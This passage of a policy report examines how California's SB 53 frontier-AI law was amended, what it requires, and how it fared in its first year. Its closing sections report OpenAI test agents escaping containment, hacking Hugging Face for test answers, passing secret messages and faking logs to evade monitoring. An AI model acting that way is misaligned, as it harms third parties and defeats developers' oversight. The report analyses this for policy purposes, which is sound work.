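More cuts followed within a week. An Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), shows that contractors still had protection at that point, that incident reports still went to the attorney general and that the attorney general could still change the definition of a large developer. It describes the penalty as "unspecified". By September 5 Wiener had amended all of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a second hearing on September 11, lists what had changed since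 July:

| Subject | July text | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue for the heaviest duties | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could create safety risks | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents |
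| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence |
| Changing which companies the law covers | Attorney general could do it by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Barred |

Newsom's office helped settle the bill's text this time. Wiener told the September 11 hearing that he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, also says that the final round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's staff and others.

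It is much harder to say who wanted which cut. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047. When the paper asked who was behind individual edits, the office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". Letters from companies and trade groups show what they disliked, but don't prove who was behind each edit.

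The lower penalty is the easiest cut to connect with lobbying. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association called even $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any punishment, but didn't get it.

San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for a disaster with 50 victims comes to $20,000 per life. That is a bit misleading, since the fine punishes a company for failing to publish a document, report an incident, tell the truth or follow its own plan, rather than for the deaths, and victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law. But the fine is small for companies of this size.

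The change to the incident categories matters more. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train its safeguards away. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft that raised the risk of a critical harm. Under the September text of SB 53, they have to report a theft only after somebody has been hurt. The amendment therefore gives up a chance for the authorities to act before the thief uses the model, though a defender of the cut could cite the expert group's advice to begin with a narrow list.

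No public record shows who wanted to drop contractors. Anthropic had asked in July 2024 for protection to cover only direct employees, but there is no sign that it repeated the request in 2025. Dropping contractors excluded outside testers and auditors, whom the experts wanted to involve more. Bommasani and colleagues had taken no firm position on contractors, writing that covering them would improve accountability and also cost companies more.

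Keeping assessments of internal models from the public has a better justification. A company uses these models for its own work and has not released them, and a detailed account of their weaknesses could help an attacker. The experts had suggested that companies could give sensitive information to the government if the government kept it safe. Even so, the trade groups thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments would steal them from the state.

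Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for the ban on local rules. It was probably an easy concession for Wiener, who had spent years overriding city governments on housing and wanted a single national law anyway.

Two of the changes made the bill stricter. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue now had to publish basic information about their models. The threshold for a catastrophic risk also fell from 100 people killed or seriously injured to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the privacy committee, had told Wiener that 100 seemed like a lot, appealing to their shared belief as Jews that every life is sacred. "We had to pick a number," Mebust said later. San Francisco Public Press dates this change to September 5, but the analysis of the September 2 text already gives 50.

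New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated ones, and required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Its terms were stricter than SB 53's, but it was still awaiting the governor's decision, whereas Wiener had already negotiated his bill with Governor Newsom.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the investors

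Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after saying only that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely" outweighed its costs. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the bill would require little change. It also argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety work and say less about it. A rule that binds every large developer reduces that temptation. It also puts Anthropic's rivals under an obligation that Anthropic had already accepted, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

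The final bill looks a lot like what Anthropic had proposed to Wicks in July 2024. Companies write and publish their own safety plans, and face penalties for ignoring them or lying about them. But SB 53 leaves out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic, itself an AI developer, had included in its proposal. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from after the vote, states that the bill does not impose "any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

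On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request was reasonable in that a company gains nothing from describing the same precautions in three formats for three governments. But the European code does not require companies to publish their safety plans in full, and publication was the main requirement SB 53 would add, so a company could have met OpenAI's test while telling Californians very little.

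Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's stance "very disingenuous" because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills. The legislature gave OpenAI only part of what it had requested. Under SB 53, the state may accept federal rules that are at least as strict, but it can't accept the European code, and it is unclear whether a private agreement with a federal agency would count. There is no evidence that this provision was written for OpenAI.

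The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised a constitutional objection to state AI bills in general. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily. At the September hearing, Assembly member Joe Patterson raised a practical version of the question, asking Wiener how the law could reach companies outside California. Wiener answered, as he had told Lofgren a year earlier, that the law applies to companies because they do business in the state.

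That shows the bill treats Californian and other companies alike, which matters to courts, but it doesn't settle how far one state may influence conduct elsewhere. The objection is weaker against SB 53 than it would have been against SB 1047, because a company can publish one safety plan for the whole country and California doesn't tell it which precautions to include.

The trade groups' main complaint was that SB 53 let small developers off too lightly, nearly the opposite of opponents' claim in 2024 that regulation would crush startups. They correctly cited the expert group's warning about thresholds based on company size, but Bommasani and colleagues had also written that a revenue threshold may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage startups. That was one of Wiener's aims. He told the hearing that he didn't want to put the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

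Opposition to SB 53 was quieter than opposition to SB 1047. San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that had registered against SB 1047. The committee's September list for SB 53 has five opponents and four groups that would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest text. Google took no public position. Meta started a political fund to resist state regulation. At the hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked why the large platforms weren't taking a position, and Wiener said he couldn't speak for them.

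None of the nine House Democrats who fought SB 1047 is on the committee's list either. The list consists of organizations, so any of the nine may still have taken a position elsewhere, such as in a letter to Newsom or a statement to the press. They would have had less to object to, since most of SB 53 came from the parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had praised. But their preference for a federal law applied equally to both bills.

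### Passage and signature

The privacy committee approved the final text on September 11, 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day, 57 to 7, according to San Francisco Public Press. FastDemocracy lists 59 votes in favor, and an analysis by the California Legislature, written before the roll call was available, gives 45 to 7. Members adding their votes late would explain the differences. On September 13 the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

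SB 1047 had received 48 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate. SB 53 received about as many in the Senate but enough in the Assembly to override a veto, so the compromises may have helped there. The comparison is rough because an election in between had changed some of the members. Wiener had enough votes to pass a stronger bill in 2024 but needed Newsom's signature, so he probably did not make all these concessions for the legislature's sake.

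Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He said California was protecting its residents "while pressing the federal government to act on national standards".

Wiener has said fairly little about what he learned, apart from his remark that liability "didn't fly". When San Francisco Public Press interviewed him on September 17, he could not recall many details of the amendments after the rush at the end of the session. At the September hearing he told Dixon that "you're always striking a balance", and that a disaster with no rules in place would provoke a reaction far worse for innovation than his bill. He had been saying much the same since 2024. The bigger change was in how he worked. After the veto he had complained that Newsom's criticisms came too late to act on, and in 2025 he negotiated with the governor's staff before the final votes.

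## What SB 53 requires and what it left out

SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the precautions. Most of the rest of the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers what else developers must disclose and to whom.

### Who has to comply

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. The developer must have used that much computing power itself, or intend to, so a startup that downloads a frontier model and adapts it has no duties. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. San Francisco Public Press named five such companies in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI,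 Google, Meta and xAI.

SB 53 has no minimum training cost like SB 1047's $100 million, so it will still apply if computing gets cheaper. But its heavier duties depend on revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train the most powerful model in the world and owe only the lighter ones.

Efficient models can also fall outside the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute threshold, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report that Newsom commissioned.

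The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
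- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and lawful activity of the federal government is exempt.

The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also covered a model that gave people precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on the power grid, the attack would therefore seem to fall outside SB 53's definition, however much damage it did.

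### What companies must publish or send to the state

Only large frontier developers need a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

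A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part, even if none did. Developers can put the required information in a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, which many already publish.

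A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a report on it. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

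Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full text on request, but SB 53 does not, so he would probably have to seek it through a lawsuit or an investigation.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

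Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the OES. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- **"Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights"** that results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company's systems. A theft alone does not count.
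- **"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."** This covers the disasters in the definition above once they have happened. The natural reading is that the harm must reach 50 victims or $1 billion.
- **"Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."** One injured person is enough, but property damage is not. A runaway model that emptied bank accounts of $200 million would not qualify. The statute doesn't define loss of control.
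- **A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".** This is the only kind that requires no harm. It must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. For example, a model might secretly disable the logs of its own activity during ordinary work. Deceiving a customer would not count, nor would openly ignoring the developer's instructions.

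The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets these definitions. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that with such a high bar, governments might learn too little to deal with future harms.

The OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also produce an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. SB 53 doesn't let the office order a company to do anything. The office can accept a comparable federal rule instead of California's only for incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks.

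### Enforcing a plan that the company wrote

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Violations include making a prohibited false statement and failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow the company's own framework. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone was hurt.

Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. If a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue hid an incident, it would break the law but could not be fined under SB 53.

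The ban on false statements is broader than anything in SB 1047, which only addressed statements about safety protocols when those statements already violated other state law. Under SB 53, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond official documents, so a company could face a fine if its chief executive told a newspaper that a model had passed a bioweapons test it had failed. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

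How much the attorney general can enforce depends on how a company words its framework. Suppose one company promises to test every model for the ability to help make a pathogen, and to release none that scores above a stated level until outside experts have checked the safeguards. If it releases such a model without the check, the attorney general can prove the violation from the company's own records. If another company promises to "consider biological risks as appropriate", a violation would be hard to prove.

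Both frameworks could satisfy SB 53 if they addressed all ten subjects. SB 1047 required protocols precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them, but SB 53 does not. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since they could be fined for breaking any specific commitment they make.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could say it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant, and that it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. This is mostly right. The company would have to justify the change publicly, but nobody has the power to reject its justification. It could change its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. The attorney general might then argue that leaving the old version on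 the website in the meantime was misleading.

The group also objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. That is true unless the company has promised to do so in its framework, because SB 53 makes such promises binding.

With no audits, Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

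### The two bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, or fine-tuned such a model at great cost | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None in the operative text |
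| Ban on unsafe release | Yes, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours, for events that raised the risk of critical harm | To the OES within 15 days, mostly for events that have already hurt people; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger |
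| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, only with harm or imminent risk; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm, for large developers only |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Public disclosure | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework, reasons for changing it and a report on each new model, with redactions |

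SB 53 also omits SB 1047's identity checks on cloud customers. CalCompute, the public computing cluster, changed very little. A consortium of 14 people from universities, labor, public interest groups and the technology field would write a plan for it by January 1, 2027, and then dissolve. As in SB 1047, the CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### What breaking a safety plan would cost

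Suppose a company's safety plan promises that outside experts will test each new model before release, but the company releases a model without those tests. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations, and the computing cost $100,000,001 at market prices, just above the $100 million threshold for coverage under SB 1047.

SB 1047 would have required developers to implement their protocols as written, so skipping the tests would have been a violation. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the computing cost, or $10 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $30 million, for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million regardless of the model's cost, and a violation can be penalized even if it causes no harm. The penalty applies only to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the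 year before.

| Result of skipping the tests | Maximum under SB 1047 | Maximum under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No harm and no imminent danger | No penalty | $1 million |
| Harm or imminent danger, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Harm or imminent danger, later violation | $30 million | $1 million |
| Harm, first violation, revenue of $500 million or less | $10 million | No penalty |

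The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. That is true when harm has occurred, particularly because SB 1047 also let the attorney general seek uncapped damages. But if the company broke its promise and no harm resulted, SB 53 allows a fine, while SB 1047 allowed only a court order.

The fine is small, though. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If keeping its promise would delay a profitable release by a week, the company might save money by breaking the promise, even if it was certain to pay the maximum. The attorney general could try to count several violations, such as a second one if the company falsely claimed to have done the tests. SB 53 does not specify how to count them.

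### The whistleblower terms

SB 53 gives special protection to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the new transparency rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

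SB 53's whistleblower protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

The main criticism is about who the whistleblower protections leave out. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, supported an early draft but told San Francisco Public Press that they were unhappy with the narrower version. The late amendments dropped contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, mistakenly lists contractors among the people the law protects.

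Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, defended the limits, telling the newspaper that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use and that the labs had real concerns about trade secrets. But SB 53 protects reports to the government and inside the company, not leaks to the press, and whistleblower reports are exempt from the public records law, so letting a contractor send the same report to the attorney general would add little risk.

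Under SB 53, employees who qualify for protection can report a catastrophic risk before it causes harm, or any violation of the transparency rules. For example, a safety tester who learns that the company is about to skip a promised test and mislead the public about it can report this before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press also claimed that, except for predictions of a catastrophe, employees have protection only after injury or death, which goes too far. The list of critical safety incidents helps determine which employees qualify, but it does not limit what they can report.

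Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute requires only reasonable cause, but her point about the high threshold is fair. An employee who thinks a model might kill ten people is below that threshold and would have to find a rule violation to report instead.

Employees outside safety roles have some protection too. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for them. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety policy often violated no law. Large developers must now follow their frameworks, so an engineer outside a safety role can report a breach and rely on section 1102.5. SB 53 does not protect that engineer for reporting a practice that is dangerous but breaks no rule.

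Wiener said SB 53 was the first law he knew of that protected reports of unsafe practices even when the practices were legal. The newspaper pointed out that federal aviation, car and railroad laws had done so for years and also covered contractors.

### What ordinary negligence law still allows

SB 53 does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law. Victims can still sue a developer for negligence, and SB 53 may give them better evidence, as SB 1047 might have.

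Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer had promised a safeguard against such attacks in its framework but had turned it off to save money. The patient's family could use the framework to show that the company foresaw this kind of attack and thought the safeguard worth having. They would still have to prove that the safeguard would probably have prevented the death. The promise also wouldn't settle what counts as reasonable care, because a company may promise more than the law requires.

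The family could also argue that the company had violated a statute, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts give such violations great weight if the statute was meant to protect people from the sort of harm that occurred. The company would reply that SB 53 is about transparency. Both sides could quote the same sentence from the findings, in which the legislature gives "more transparency" as the aim but adds that safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

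Other companies' frameworks could also serve as evidence. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If four of five large developers publish a plan that includes a particular test, a victim can ask why the fifth did not run it. This gives companies a reason not to make their frameworks too vague. But if all five plans are weak, a developer can point to the others in its defense. Following a framework would also help a developer show that it had been careful, though courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show this.

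SB 53's operative text contains no duty of care. "Due care" appears only in the findings, and the attorney general can't sue a company for failing to take due care. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* nonetheless credits the law with creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

A published plan doesn't remove the limits of negligence law. Ramakrishnan wants courts to compensate more economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He also wants juries to hear some cases in which a model malfunctioned badly but the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. He proposes these changes because victims often can't rely on existing law in such cases. According to the California Legislature's analysis, AB 316, another bill from the same session, would stop defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomous conduct. Victims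 would still have to prove the rest of their case.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for catastrophes because they consider enormous damages unfair. Suits can also take years, and most settle without a judgment from which other developers could learn what reasonable care means.

### Whether SB 53 was a retreat

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. It holds a company only to the standard the company wrote for itself, whereas under SB 1047 a company that followed its own protocol could still have broken the law if the protocol was careless. Unlike under SB 1047, the attorney general cannot use the statute to stop an unreasonably dangerous release and has no audit report to read. Weil had argued in 2024 that even SB 1047 did too little, because developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Newsom himself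 said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The reactions of companies that had opposed SB 1047 also suggest that they found SB 53 less burdensome. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Meta called it "a positive step" and that OpenAI was pleased with its path toward harmonization with federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz still complained that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze out startups, but this objection is weak because the law's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

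Defenders of SB 53 think disclosure should come first. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called it "evidence-generating policy", since nobody yet knows which harms will matter most. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that timely disclosures will give the state the data it needs to address risks as they emerge. The reports on new models fit this argument well, whereas SB 1047 made developers keep their test results but did not require them to publish a summary for each model.

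The incident rules fit it badly, because most of them produce evidence only after somebody has been injured.

How much the public will learn is also uncertain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) that she did not see "a huge sea change", because many of the biggest labs already published the necessary information. She still thought a requirement was better than nothing.

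SB 53 imposed weaker safety duties than SB 1047, but it improved on some of the earlier bill's disclosure rules and allowed fines before any harm occurs. It also improved on the law in force in 2025, under which a developer could stop publishing its safety policy at any time. A large developer can still weaken its policy, but it now has to publish the new version and explain the change.

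## The law's first year and the OpenAI incident it did not cover

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. On August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it. A month later, the San Francisco news site Mission Local quoted her in a detailed article on the law's weaknesses. The article mentions no fine or lawsuit under SB 53.

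Her doubt is easy to understand. Anyone can look up whether a company has published a safety framework, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the company follows it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), large developers report on their internal models to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) in confidence, and the first public summaries of incident and whistleblower reports aren't due until 2027, after the law's first year.

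The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows this as long as a company publishes and explains any change to its framework.

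In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still placed California at the beginning of implementation. It listed basic questions the state had yet to settle, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. The lead writer, Scott Singer, had also helped lead Newsom's expert report. One of his co-writers has since joined the OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Newsom's 2024 advisers, has joined Anthropic, so both the state and a company it oversees employ people who know the law's reasoning well.

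### Trump's order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that sought a uniform national policy on AI and discouraged states from making their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener attacked the order at a conference in Washington in February, saying it was absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. He also said SB 53 would make a good national standard, though Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued three months earlier that the law was too weak for that.

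An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state statute. SB 53 yields only where federal law preempts it, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026. The order has had little visible effect on SB 53. The law took effect on schedule, the OES was interpreting it in August, and the Assembly held an oversight hearing on it in October. The federal government could still challenge the law in court, or Congress could override it.

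The order did not stop other states either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, despite active federal opposition to state laws. It lists SB 53 and legislation in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Several days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

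At a joint Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the OES, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But an AI company's own models did the hacking in this case, so that answer is not as fair as it would be if criminals had hacked an AI company.

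The OES was clearly right that the break-in did not fit three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the break-in, and the agents were looking for test answers rather than weights.

Loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone, so it wasn't enough that the agents had escaped OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense. The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added "death or bodily injury" to both of these definitions. Without those words in the definition of loss of control, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the escape.

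The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own list of critical safety incidents, in which the theft of model weights counts even if it damages only property. The legislature apparently narrowed one list without narrowing the other, which suggests it amended the bill in a hurry.

The break-in also fell far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The law counts intangible property, so stolen data could add to the damage, but nothing reported about Hugging Face's losses comes near the $1 billion threshold.

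### The definition that may have fit

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this definition requires no injury or damage. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the break-in and reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If that helped them get around OpenAI's monitoring, their behavior fits the first part of the definition.

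The definition then excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) likewise describes the reporting duty as limited to behavior outside an evaluation. The exclusion is narrower than that, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that it should have expected some deception, since it had switched off the models' safety filters and told them to hack, but a company can expect a behavior without having designed a test to elicit it.

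The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's best argument is on this point. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, but the casualties or damage at risk must reach the law's high thresholds. It is reasonable to doubt that stealing test answers demonstrates such a risk, but also reasonable to think that agents able to break into a technology company unasked could do far worse to a hospital network.

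The OES may not have had METR's findings when it spoke on August 10, and the legislators at the hearing may not have been thinking about deception. Their background paper, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarized the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omitted the deception clause. The state's conclusion is defensible, but less clear-cut than the officials and most press coverage suggested.

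The law also required OpenAI to follow its own framework, which must cover the internal use of its models. If the framework promised specific containment or monitoring for this sort of test and OpenAI didn't provide it, the attorney general could seek a fine even if OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. The statute doesn't define internal use, so OpenAI might argue that a test doesn't count.

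### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it, but it is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in or made OpenAI pay for it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. Both happened here, since OpenAI had asked its models to hack within a test and they attacked another company without being asked. The bill did not require an injury, and its reporting rule had no exception for tests.

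OpenAI could have argued that the break-in only revealed an existing danger and fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Relying on that argument would have been risky, because agents with strong hacking skills were active on the open internet for several days, which made serious damage more likely than if they had stayed in the test environment.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the July break-in, so a report to the state might have added little to what soon appeared in the news. The 72-hour rule would have mattered more for incidents that companies didn't disclose. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report connecting the company to agents that hijacked a German website the same month. If those events met the bill's definition, the attorney general would have learned of them weeks before the attack on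 Hugging Face and could have asked what OpenAI was doing about them.

It is harder to judge whether SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. Its duty of reasonable care would have applied to OpenAI even before it trained the models. But the bill's ban on using dangerous models exempted "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could still have tested how well a model hacks. It also had a good reason to switch off the safety filters, because a test with the filters on mostly measures the filters. The dispute would have been about whether such a test was reasonable without containment strong enough to hold the agents.

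SB 1047's duty of care was also aimed at much larger disasters than this one. A developer could have taken sensible precautions against mass casualties and still let its agents break into another company's servers. The shutdown capability the bill required wouldn't have helped until OpenAI realized its agents were loose, and by then Hugging Face had ended the attack.

The annual audits that SB 1047 would have required from 2026 had a better chance of making a difference. An auditor probably would not have found the previously unknown software flaw that let the agents out, but might have asked how quickly OpenAI would notice an escape. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped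 up state policy by "about two years". Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that an auditor would have caught the problem by July, when some of the first audits might not have been finished.

The case for audits is strongest for the period after the break-in. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

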